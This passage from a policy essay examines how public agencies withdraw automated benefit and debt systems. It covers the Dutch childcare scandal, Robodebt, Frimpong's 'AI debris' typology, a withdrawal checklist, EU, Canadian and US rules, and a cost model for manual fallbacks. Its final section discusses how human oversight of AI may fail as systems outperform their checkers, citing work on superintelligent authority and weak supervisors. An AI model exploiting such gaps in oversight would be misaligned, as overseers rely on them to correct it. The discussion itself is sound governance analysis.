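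Public bodies seem to need reliable records as well as enough staff when they withdraw a system. Denmark still employed collection staff in 2015, but they could not tell which of millions of debts were valid. Even if SKAT had kept every post it cut, caseworkers would have faced the same wrong dates. But a larger staff could have checked the claims sooner, so the staff shortage and the poor data made each other worse.

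A public body may keep running a system even when it would be easy to stop. Robodebt, for example, ran for years. Amsterdam, by contrast, ended Smart Check after a disappointing pilot.

The evidence does not show how much each of these differences contributed. In Folketinget's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015), the minister told a parliamentary committee that nobody could isolate EFI's effect on the arrears, because many other things influenced them. The arrears had risen from DKK 56.0 billion to 80.4 billion between 2006 and 2012, before EFI existed. SKAT also faced shrinking budgets and tougher efficiency targets from 2011 to 2014, according to Statsrevisorerne's *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, a report by parliament's auditors. Those pressures could have damaged debt collection whatever software SKAT used.

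The causes also overlap in Canada's case. The government cut the advisers, removed functions and skipped the pilot in the same few years, and federal pay rules were unusually complicated. England reversed course after hundreds of thousands of families had received bad news on the same morning, and a government under less pressure might have taken longer even with the teachers' grades available. Separating these explanations would require a comparison that none of these cases provides, such as two similar agencies that stopped using the same software, one with trained staff and one without.

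### What remains after the switch-off

When a public body stops using a system, the decisions the system has already made remain in the body's files. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for anything that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system and still affects the organisation's decisions, reputation or abilities. The preprint distinguishes six kinds of debris and gives auditors a question for recognising each.

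Data debris is the system's classifications that remain in current records. If the fictional agency's software had marked 3,000 people as having undeclared income because of their student loans, that mark might lead a caseworker to refuse them again next year. Procedural debris is a workflow that still assumes the system's output exists, such as a form with a box for the risk score. Capability debris is lost skill, which an auditor can detect by asking whether staff could do the original task competently today. Frimpong bases this category partly on the case of Finnish accountants who had to relearn fixed-asset accounting.

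The remaining kinds of debris concern people and trust. Equity debris is the harm that particular people still suffer from the system's past decisions. Accountability debris exists when the organisation cannot name anyone responsible for repairing that harm. Legitimacy debris is distrust among people the system never affected personally.

Frimpong applies the scheme to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out possibly fraudulent applications, and dual nationality counted as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, according to a parliamentary inquiry that Frimpong cites. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and child-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer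 than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

The number of people entitled to redress kept rising after that. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. A family that has lost its home needs more than the return of the original payment, and its losses grow with each year it waits.

The tax authority also kept a register of about 270,000 people it suspected of fraud. It shut the register down in February 2020, but staff had already used it for years and passed information from it to other public bodies. Somebody who had never heard of the register could have been refused a payment plan because of it. Deleting the register did not undo those refusals and made it harder for people to find out what had happened to them, so the authority had to preserve a copy.

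The Dutch case supports Frimpong's claim that harm can outlast a system, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. Officials used the model to select families to examine. They then demanded that families repay a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, under a strict reading of the law that the courts upheld until 2019. If the authority had switched off the model in 2014 and changed nothing else, caseworkers could still have ruined families they selected by hand.

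Frimpong's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, but Frimpong acknowledges that there is almost no public evidence about what happened afterwards. The preprint is conceptual and does not measure how common any kind of debris is. Denmark's debt records are probably a clearer example of data debris than either of Frimpong's examples, although EFI was not a learning system and inherited many of its errors.

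### An orderly withdrawal

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step checklist for withdrawing a system, with the documents that an auditor should expect to see at each step. It covers evidence and remediation well but includes little on keeping the service running. Repairing service gaps comes up only in step ten, although a benefits agency has to deal with them in the first week. The sequence below draws on both the checklist and what went wrong in the four cases.

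The agency first suspends the system. A director with the authority to do so signs a dated order listing the decisions the software may no longer make. The order also has to stop actions based on earlier decisions, such as debt letters and deductions from benefits, or the agency will keep collecting money it may have to return. Nobody should correct the software yet, because a hurried repair could destroy the evidence of what it did.

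The agency should preserve that evidence next, preferably on the same day. It needs the version of the software that was running, its rules and settings, the applications it received, the decisions it made and a log of who acted on them. Staff should suspend any routine deletion of old files and store a copy of the evidence where neither the supplier nor the casework unit can alter it. The agency may have to rely on that copy in a dispute with the supplier.

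The caseworkers begin the manual fallback within five working days, starting with the urgent claims among the roughly 1,900 that will be waiting by then. Existing claimants continue to receive the same amount as their last payment unless there is reason to think it was wrong. The director also sets a date, well before the fallback's time limit, for deciding whether to repair the software, replace it or recruit more caseworkers.

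The agency then has to tell claimants whether their payments will continue, whether an earlier decision about them may be wrong, and what they have to do, which should be as little as possible. Tribunals and advice centres need the same information, or they will handle hundreds of identical cases one at a time. Any public body that received the software's output needs a warning not to rely on it. Denmark plans to notify the public creditors and to write to everyone whose written-off debt exceeds DKK 200, a sensible threshold that avoids sending millions of letters about trivial sums.

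Redoing the affected decisions takes longer. If the student-loan error went unnoticed for three years, about 3,000 claimants received a wrong decision, and deciding their claims again would take 1,500 hours. The ten caseworkers on the fallback have no time for that, so the agency should use the former caseworkers on its reserve list. They should work from the original documents. Claimants should not have to prove that the software was wrong, as they had to under Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system. Each corrected decision must also replace the old one in every database that holds a copy.

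Compensation should start before the agency has finished the last file. The agency owes each person the missing benefit, probably with interest, and some people will have lost more than that. At an average of €1,200 each, the missing payments would total €3.6 million, which the finance director must find in a year when manual work is already raising costs. A fixed sum is quick to pay but will be too much for some people and too little for others, while individual assessment is fairer but can take years. The Dutch government tried to combine the two by making a standard payment of €30,000 and then assessing each parent's actual losses, but the assessments held up the process. For small amounts, the agency could apply the Danish reasoning in reverse and pay without checking whenever a check would cost more than the claim.

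One person should be responsible for the remaining work, with a budget and a duty to report publicly until the last case is closed. The agency can appoint that person on the day of the freeze, but the job must continue after the project ends, when the original team has dispersed and the newspapers have lost interest. The work includes removing the software's marks from old records, rewriting forms that still refer to it, and checking a year later that staff have not gone back to the old rule out of habit.

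Frimpong points out that organisations have a strong reason to avoid this step, because an agency that documents its failure and names a responsible officer produces evidence that claimants' lawyers will use against it. Frimpong therefore doubts that many would follow the checklist voluntarily, and suggests that regulators or procurement contracts require it. The preprint also recommends some legal protection for staff who report faults in good faith, as aviation has for its incident reports. Without that protection, Frimpong expects the organisations with the least to hide to be the ones that adopt the checklist.

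## What do laws and official rules require?

Some governments' rules on AI and automated decisions already cover parts of an orderly withdrawal. They commonly call for a power to stop a system and for people competent to judge it. They rarely require a public body to keep what it needs to continue its work without the system, and the provisions that address this are mostly voluntary or concern outages.

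The table sorts duties from four sets of rules. The EU's AI Act is legislation. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the US memorandum M-25-21 bind federal departments and agencies. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary.

| Instrument | Power to stop the system | Competence to judge it | Means to carry on without it |
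|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can interrupt the system, and the body using it must suspend it if it appears to present a risk | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Backup plans are an optional way to make the system robust |
| Canada's directive (2023 version) | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Training and expert review increase with impact | Continuity plans for higher-impact systems, in case the system is "unavailable" |
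| US M-25-21 | Agencies must "safely discontinue" high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards | Periodic training for operators, and an independent reviewer before use | A fail-safe "when practicable", but no duty to keep the service running |
| NIST framework | Mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system | Organisations define and assess operators' proficiency | Organisations consider non-AI alternatives and prepare for failures of suppliers' systems |

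### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and decide "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

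When a benefits office stops an automated system, it reaches a safe state only if someone keeps paying claimants, and Article 14 does not require the provider or the public body to arrange that.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide, describes the division of labour as "Provider builds it, deployer staffs it". If a deployer has reason to think that using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the supervising authority, and suspend its use. The fictional agency would therefore have a legal duty to stop its software in some circumstances, even if it had no caseworkers who could take over.

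The Act mentions backups only as an option. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A standby server would be one such solution. Recital 75, an explanatory passage that the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation. A fail-safe plan in this sense is another way to stop the system and does not provide a way to decide claims afterwards.

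These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities' existing systems until August 2030 to comply.

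The Act does not cover some of the software in this field, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Such a program could produce the agency's student-loan error, and one did produce Australia's Robodebt calculation.

### Canada's directive

Canada's rules are broader in this respect. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and lists rules-based systems among its examples. It covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which would exclude the Phoenix payroll system, launched in 2016.

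The duties depend on a system's impact level, which runs from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high and irreversible). A department finds the level by completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. If the fictional agency's software were at Level III, officials would have to make the final decision on all 100,000 claims a year, though a three-minute review of each would satisfy the wording.

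Level III systems also need approval from the deputy head (the department's most senior official), and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee that oversees spending). Staff need no training at Level I, but at Level IV they must take recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they have taken them.

Some duties help a department question its supplier. If the software is proprietary, the department must receive and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to test the software for an audit or a court case, and to let outside experts examine it. A department with those rights could find out which version produced a disputed decision.

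The directive also contained the clearest duty to prepare for working without the system. Osler's *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's note on the original 2019 rules, lists "contingency plans and backup systems" among the requirements. The 2023 version required no plan for Level I systems, but departments using higher-impact systems had to establish recovery strategies and business continuity plans "should the automated decision system be unavailable".

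This duty applied only when a system was "unavailable", so it did not cover software that was running but applying a wrong rule. The directive also did not require departments to test whether staff could still decide cases by hand.

The continuity duty may no longer be in force. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, removed the continuity clause and the matching row in the table of impact levels. It strengthened other safeguards, so that staff would be able to override the system at every level and departments would record overrides and complaints and use them to correct faults. The government adopted amendments on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises them as improving transparency, senior accountability, testing and consistency with other policies, and does not mention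 continuity.

The drafters may have deleted the 2023 clause because they saw it as a duplicate. It referred departments to the Directive on Security Management, which already requires continuity planning across government. But a security officer who plans for floods and power cuts may not think to check whether anyone can still calculate a benefit without the software. The deleted clause at least made that the responsibility of the official in charge of the programme.

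### M-25-21 in the United States

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told US federal agencies in 2025 to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. His memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, defines a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that deciding claims for critical federal benefits, or checking those claims for fraud, is high-impact.

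The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and human oversight. People affected must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that the safeguards were in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

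This duty to stop is stronger than the one most public bodies face, but the memorandum does not impose a matching duty to keep the service going. Agencies must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The right to human review requires only enough people to decide the cases that are appealed. If 2% of the fictional agency's claimants appealed, it would need to decide 2,000 claims a year by hand, which a single caseworker could do.

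The impact assessment is the part of the memorandum that comes closest to covering a fallback. An agency must compare the AI's expected benefits with its existing processes and document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI". It could record here how long its staff could work without the AI, but the memorandum would not require it to keep a fallback.

Agencies can also avoid the duty to stop. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that can no longer work without its AI has a better argument for a waiver than one with thirty trained caseworkers who could do the work, so losing that fallback makes it easier to keep a system without the safeguard. Vought limited waivers by requiring the officer to make the decision personally, review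 it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and by requiring the agency to publish a summary. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Like the AI Act, M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". By its own terms, the memo also creates no rights for the public, so people could not sue to enforce it.

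### The Homeland Security inventory

The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline for showing that it had complied. It has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, some not yet in operation. Its updated inventory, published only in July 2026, described safeguards for many of them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares this inventory with January's version.

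Some tools had changed category. Customs and Border Protection had previously listed a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact. It now listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, which freed the agency from the minimum safeguards. The agency gave no reason and removed the risk information it had published earlier. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

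Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads number plates back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet some other conditions. ICE did not explain the change and deleted the entries on safeguards, which were all marked "in-progress".

Other changes are easier to defend. The department said that a database of visa applicants works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. It also raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described the safeguards, which Bowman welcomed. But it declared an appeal process "not applicable" to that tool, and he objected that a wrong result could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

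The department retired four uses. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five according to how likely they seemed to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The retirement shows that the department can stop using a high-impact tool after seven years, but it would be better evidence of a capacity to withdraw if the department had explained how officers now assess the same cases and whether their assessments are as good.

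Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what happened between April and July to the tools whose safeguards the department had not yet described. If the tools lacked the safeguards, the department should have stopped using them. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. It may have had safeguards and been slow to publish them. A deleted entry also does not prove that anyone removed the safeguard. Bowman gave the department credit for revising the inventory at all, and Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt.

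Still, the episode shows a weakness in the rule. An agency facing the deadline could comply, stop using the tool or reclassify it, and reclassifying takes the least work. An agency that could easily do without the tool would have less reason to reclassify it.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI risk management framework in January 2023 for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It lists outcomes that organisations should achieve but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. Organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for using those mechanisms. They should also have procedures for decommissioning systems safely, without creating new risks.

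NIST also asks organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems" when they decide how to manage a risk, and to have contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI or data. Together, these two outcomes would give the fictional agency a reasonable starting point for a manual fallback, since they cover a comparison with manual work before it buys the software and a plan for failures of the supplier's product. But the framework is voluntary, and an agency that adopts it can decide for itself that a short plan on paper is enough.

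### Does any rule require a fallback?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. Perez, a law professor, argues that lawmakers think too much about the off switch and too little about who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

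Perez also examined about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models from different laboratories classified under rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. Using two models is only a partial check, since they may make the same mistakes. The results suggest that a public body should not neglect legal authority while it trains its caseworkers.

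Perez proposes redundancy and "AI-independent fallbacks" in case an attempt to stop an AI system fails. A benefits agency also needs a fallback when the stop succeeds, because claims keep arriving. The proposal implies that existing law does not supply such fallbacks. A stronger claim would be that no legal instrument requires public bodies to be able to deliver a service without AI.

Canada's directive required continuity plans for higher-impact systems, at least until the 2025 amendments. NIST also sets out contingency processes, but they are voluntary. The EU's exit rules for financial firms require continuity of service, but they do not cover benefits agencies.

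General emergency laws cover some of the situations in which a public body must work without an automated system. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local councils and some other public bodies to plan, as far as reasonably practicable, to continue their functions in an emergency. A cyberattack that stopped a council's services might count as an emergency if it threatened serious harm to people's welfare. A council's own decision to suspend software because of a faulty rule probably would not.

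In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people the right to contest significant decisions made solely by automated means and obtain human intervention. The right applies to simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so it covers software that the AI Act and M-25-21 leave out. To honour it, a public body needs staff who can reconsider decisions, but only for people who ask, as with appeals under M-25-21.

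The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form: none of the four instruments requires a public body to show that it can deliver an acceptable service after deliberately withdrawing a system.

### Duties without a budget or a named person

Even a clear duty to stop a system can fail if it isn't assigned to anyone in particular. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man became caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. An office where everyone may report a fault but no one has to act on it risks the same kind of failure.

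M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, but makes the agency as a whole responsible for discontinuing a non-compliant use. Some agencies are choosing a responsible official themselves. According to the National Law Review, the Department of Veterans Affairs is giving its chief AI officer the authority to suspend or terminate uses that lack the minimum safeguards, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is giving the same authority to its chief information officer. Canada's directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible unless the deputy head names someone else. The AI Act requires each deployer to choose people with the right authority, but the duty need not fall to a senior official.

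The rules leave a bigger gap on funding. M-25-21 says agencies must allocate "appropriate resources", and the AI Act calls for "necessary" support for overseers, but neither sets an amount or protects the posts from cuts. A finance director at the fictional agency could remove half the casework unit without breaking either rule, as long as a trained person still watched the software and handled appeals.

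A legislature could close the gap with a short legal duty. For the fictional agency, the law might require the head of casework to be able to decide all urgent claims without the software for three months, to demonstrate this every year on real claims, and to publish the result. The agency would have to list the cost of the caseworkers separately in its budget, and the director would have to report how many urgent claims the remaining staff could decide before approving any cut to that amount.

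## Is the capacity worth its cost as automated systems improve?

A legal duty to keep a manual fallback would cost the fictional agency money every year, and in most years the agency would not need the fallback. The finance director will want to know whether the money is well spent, especially if the software keeps improving. This is like deciding whether to buy insurance, and a similar calculation helps to answer the question.

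### A rule for the decision

Let *q* be the chance that the agency has to stop its system in a given year. Stopping costs *L*<sub>0</sub> if the agency has no retained capacity and *L*<sub>1</sub> if it has some, and the capacity itself costs *c* a year. The agency should keep the capacity if

*q*(*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>) > *c*

Suppose *c* is €1 million. That might pay for ten caseworkers at €60,000 each, an analyst and a lawyer who check decisions, and a yearly rehearsal of switching suppliers. Without this capacity, a stoppage would cost €30 million in hurried hiring, an emergency contract, compensation and harm to households left without income. With it, the loss would be €8 million, because urgent payments would continue and a successor would be ready sooner. The capacity saves €22 million per stoppage, so it breaks even if *q* is 1/22, or about 4.5% a year.

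These figures are illustrative, and the answer depends on what the agency includes in them. *c* should cover only extra spending. If the caseworkers spend half their time on appeals that someone would have to decide anyway, €300,000 of their pay is excluded from *c* and the break-even chance falls to 3.2%. The losses should include those that claimants bear. A finance director who counted only the agency's own budget might put *L*<sub>0</sub> at €10 million and *L*<sub>1</sub> at €6 million, and the capacity would then seem worthwhile only if *q* exceeded 25%.

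The agency can apply the same rule to each addition. Ten more caseworkers would cost €600,000 a year. If they reduced *L*<sub>1</sub> from €8 million to €6 million, hiring them would be worthwhile only when *q* exceeded 30%. A small team for urgent claims can therefore be a good investment even if a team large enough to do all the work is not.

Canada's Phoenix payroll project gives a rough comparison. If its failure cost C$3 billion and keeping the old pay advisers would have avoided half of that, then keeping them would have been worth giving up the whole expected saving of C$70 million a year at a *q* of 4.7%. But Phoenix is a known disaster, and a fair test would also include payroll projects that went well.

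### Estimating the chance of a stoppage

The agency knows what it pays in salaries, but it has little evidence about *q*. Suppose its software has run for eight years without a stoppage. If *q* were 4.5%, the agency would still have had a 69% chance of seeing no stoppages in that time. At 95% confidence, its record is compatible with any yearly chance of a stoppage up to 31%. To rule out 4.5% at the same confidence level, it would need about 65 years without a stoppage.

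Sharing records with other agencies is of limited help. If 20 similar agencies had three stoppages between them in eight years, the best estimate would be 3 in 160 agency-years, or 1.9% a year. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 5.5%, which would still include the break-even point.

Officials can instead estimate the yearly chance of each cause separately. They might put a serious fault at 2%, a supplier's collapse or a contract dispute at 1.5%, and a cyberattack or adverse court ruling at 1%, for a total of roughly 4.5%. Each number is a guess, but a lawyer or an engineer can challenge a specific guess more easily than a single total.

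Even the chance of a serious fault is hard to judge from an agency's error statistics. In December 2021 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool to process veterans' claims faster. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in the 2021 fiscal year and more than 329,000 in 2026. Employees say the tool misses key details in documents, while the department says there is no evidence that it causes errors.

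The count alone does not settle the dispute, because Congress widened eligibility in 2022 and the department received many more claims. Reviewers also sent back a growing share of decisions. Volume alone would not explain that, but less experienced staff or more complicated claims might. A better test would compare similar claims prepared with and without the tool, and the department would need staff who still gather evidence by hand to run it.

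The agency could also be wrong about *q*. If it keeps the capacity and *q* is really 1%, it spends €780,000 a year more than it can expect to save. If it gives up the capacity and *q* is really 10%, it loses an expected €1.2 million a year. The second mistake would also take longer to correct, because the agency can close a casework unit in months but may need years to rebuild one.

An agency without checks may have few stoppages because it never notices its errors, so *q* should be the chance that the agency ought to stop the software, whether or not it would notice.

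### Benefits that come without a stoppage

The capacity has some value even in years when the agency keeps its software. An agency that could leave its supplier can negotiate a lower price, which in the earlier example was worth up to €200,000 a year. Regular checks also find errors sooner. If they caught the student-loan error after three months instead of three years, about 250 claimants would receive a wrong decision instead of 3,000. If each wrong decision does €1,200 of harm, this would avoid €3.3 million of harm. With a 5% chance of such an error each year, early detection is worth an average of €165,000 a year.

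Writing *b* for the yearly value of bargaining power and *d* for that of early detection, the rule becomes

*q*(*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>) + *b* + *d* > *c*

With these figures, the break-even chance falls from 4.5% to 2.9%. The agency must not count the same benefit twice, for instance by also including late detection in *L*<sub>0</sub>.

Some harm cannot sensibly be given a price. Compensation from the Dutch tax authority, for example, cannot give parents back the years they missed with children who were taken into care. For such harm, an agency could set a limit instead. It might decide that no household without other income should wait more than ten days for a payment, and buy the cheapest capacity that meets this limit, whatever the formula gives. It would then use the formula only for spending above that amount.

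### Cities that keep part of a contracted service

Local governments faced a similar choice when they contracted out services such as refuse collection. Some hired a contractor for most streets and kept city crews for the rest. *Plural governance for the management of local public services* traces the evidence on such arrangements to work by Miranda and Lerner in 1995. Keeping some crews lets a city compare the contractor's costs with its own and take over if the contract fails.

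Governments also change their minds about what to contract out. Warner and Hefetz's report *Privatization and the market role of local government*, published by the US think tank the Economic Policy Institute, describes how Chautauqua County, New York, privatised some services in the 1990s and brought others back in-house. The county's funds had grown by 1997, but it had also begun sharing services with neighbours and rewarding efficiency, so the growth is weak evidence for any one of these policies. The report warns that contractors do not always face real competition. A badly specified contract can then save money at the expense of quality.

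Mixed provision became more common in American local government between 1992 and 2002. In later research, Warner and Hefetz associate it with fewer reversals of privatisation and more new contracting. Hirschman's account of exit and voice offers one explanation, since a contractor has more reason to fix problems if the city could do the work itself. But the association could also arise because cities that mix provision are better managed. *Plural governance* notes that there is little research on why governments choose to mix provision.

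The comparison with benefits software only partly holds. Residents know whether a crew emptied their bins, but a claimant may not know that her payment is wrong, so an agency has to work harder to compare its caseworkers with its software. Refuse routes are also easy to divide, whereas a second software system has large fixed costs even if it handles only a tenth of the claims. The closest equivalent of a city crew is a team that permanently decides a fifth of claims by hand. Like the crew, it does the work every day and produces a running comparison of cost and quality. This evidence offers much less support for a fallback team that practises once a year.

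### Objections about money and accuracy

The €1 million could instead give about 800 claimants an extra €1,200 each. Those people need help now, while the stoppage may never happen. The agency can account for this in the rule by setting *c* at the value of the best alternative use. If a euro spent elsewhere would do €1.50 of good, *c* becomes €1.5 million and the break-even chance rises to 6.8%. An agency that estimated *q* at 4.5% should then spend the money elsewhere, unless bargaining power, early detection or its minimum standard gave it enough further reason to keep the capacity.

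Stopping a good system also does harm. MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden* quotes the VA's acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, who associates a tool for identifying patients at risk of opioid overdose with a 22% decrease in mortality. She also said an AI-assisted colonoscopy tool had increased the detection of precancerous growths by 21%. These are the department's own figures, and the first is only an association. If they are right, switching off either tool could lead to more deaths, even if doctors could manage without it. *L*<sub>1</sub> has to include that loss, and a hospital should spend more on finding out whether a tool is faulty before switching it off.

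Critics can also object that caseworkers may be less accurate than the software they replace. Suppose caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong, while the software gets half of the 2,000 student-loan claims wrong but only 2% of the others, for a total of 2,960 errors a year. Stopping the whole system would make matters worse, because deciding all 100,000 claims by hand would produce 8,000 errors. If caseworkers took over only the student-loan claims, the total would fall to 2,120. The objection is therefore a good reason to build a system in separable parts, so that the agency can withdraw only the faulty one.

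A complete stop may still be necessary after a cyberattack or the loss of a supplier. The alternative to caseworkers with an 8% error rate is then no decisions at all. Assessing fairness also requires comparing caseworkers and the automated system on the same files, because either can be biased.

An untested fallback may not work. If it has only a 50% chance of working, the expected saving halves and the break-even chance doubles to 9.1%. It may even increase the danger if managers take more risks because they trust it. Testing is therefore one of the best investments available. At a *q* of 4.5%, a yearly drill that raised the chance of success from 50% to 90% would be worth almost €400,000 a year, probably far more than the drill would cost.

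### When the staff have already gone

In some agencies, budget cuts may have settled this question before anyone compared the capacity's value with its cost. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

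Rojas wanted to limit AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to "minimal privileges, minimal role". They would work without human involvement only where an agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. Staff would monitor the tools and networks continuously. He also called for regulation, citing railways and nuclear energy as precedents. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed about human involvement. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences.

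These precautions would limit the damage from a hijacked or runaway agent, which is a security officer's main concern. They would do little about the student-loan error. An agent permitted only to decide claims could still apply the wrong rule to every one, and it would report those decisions as normal.

Rojas has a stronger case against having a person approve every output. Doing so takes the fictional agency 5,000 hours a year, while the quarterly sample checks take about 300 and are more likely to reveal a faulty rule. An agency that stopped approving each decision could spend part of the time saved on the sample checks and the fallback team. If it spent none of that time on them, it would lose both the routine approval and the means of noticing what had gone wrong.

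The VA says a person still decides every disability claim. But FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised staff cuts affecting 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She said automated tools often produced incorrect information and examiners felt like unpaid software testers. Her party is in opposition, and the department disputes that automation causes errors. Still, requiring a person to decide each claim gives little protection if the remaining examiners have too many claims to read.

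The lack of staff results from this year's budget, which a legislature can change, though only slowly. In the meantime, the agency should tell ministers which systems it could not stop and avoid automating any other work it could not take back.

### When the system is better than its checkers

The hardest objection to answer is that keeping this capacity will become pointless as systems improve. A caseworker who gets 8% of claims wrong seems a poor judge of software that gets 0.5% wrong, since when they disagree, she will usually be the one who is wrong.

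*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Theories of government assume that the people overseeing an authority have minds roughly comparable to those of the people who exercise it. Overseers must be able to follow the authority's reasons, notice when it acts arbitrarily and judge its record. Rost finds that under a hypothetical superintelligent authority, safeguards that normally work separately, such as accountability and the power to correct, begin to fail together because they all depend on human oversight. Today's benefits software is far from superintelligent, but at particular tasks it may already be better than the people who check it.

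Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Suppose the software has to cite a document for every income figure and a legal provision for every rule it applies. A caseworker might need half an hour to find the relevant payslip among 60 pages, but she can confirm in a minute that the cited page shows €1,850. If checking a whole decision this way took five minutes, checking a sample of 149 would take about 12 hours instead of 75.

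Checking only the evidence that the software cites misses whatever it left out. In April 2026, according to FedScoop, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters had omitted findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A reviewer using this method could have approved all of them. Caseworkers therefore still need to decide some files from the original documents.

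A second AI system can help find omissions. It could read each whole file and list anything the decision ignored, and a caseworker could then look at the page and judge whether it matters. She can do this without being better at searching than either system. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partially oversaw stronger models, which is somewhat encouraging, but the size of the gap remains uncertain. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so two that agree may both be wrong.

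The agency can test such a checker by planting 100 omissions. If the checker finds 70, its true success rate on omissions of that kind is probably between 60% and 79%. The test covers only mistakes that people have thought of, so it cannot replace the random sample of cases that caseworkers decide unaided.

Neither method works well where nobody can establish the right answer. If software predicts which families will need help in ten years, officials can eventually check its predictions, but by then they will have relied on it for a decade. They could give it less authority, for example by letting it offer families extra help but not refuse them help.

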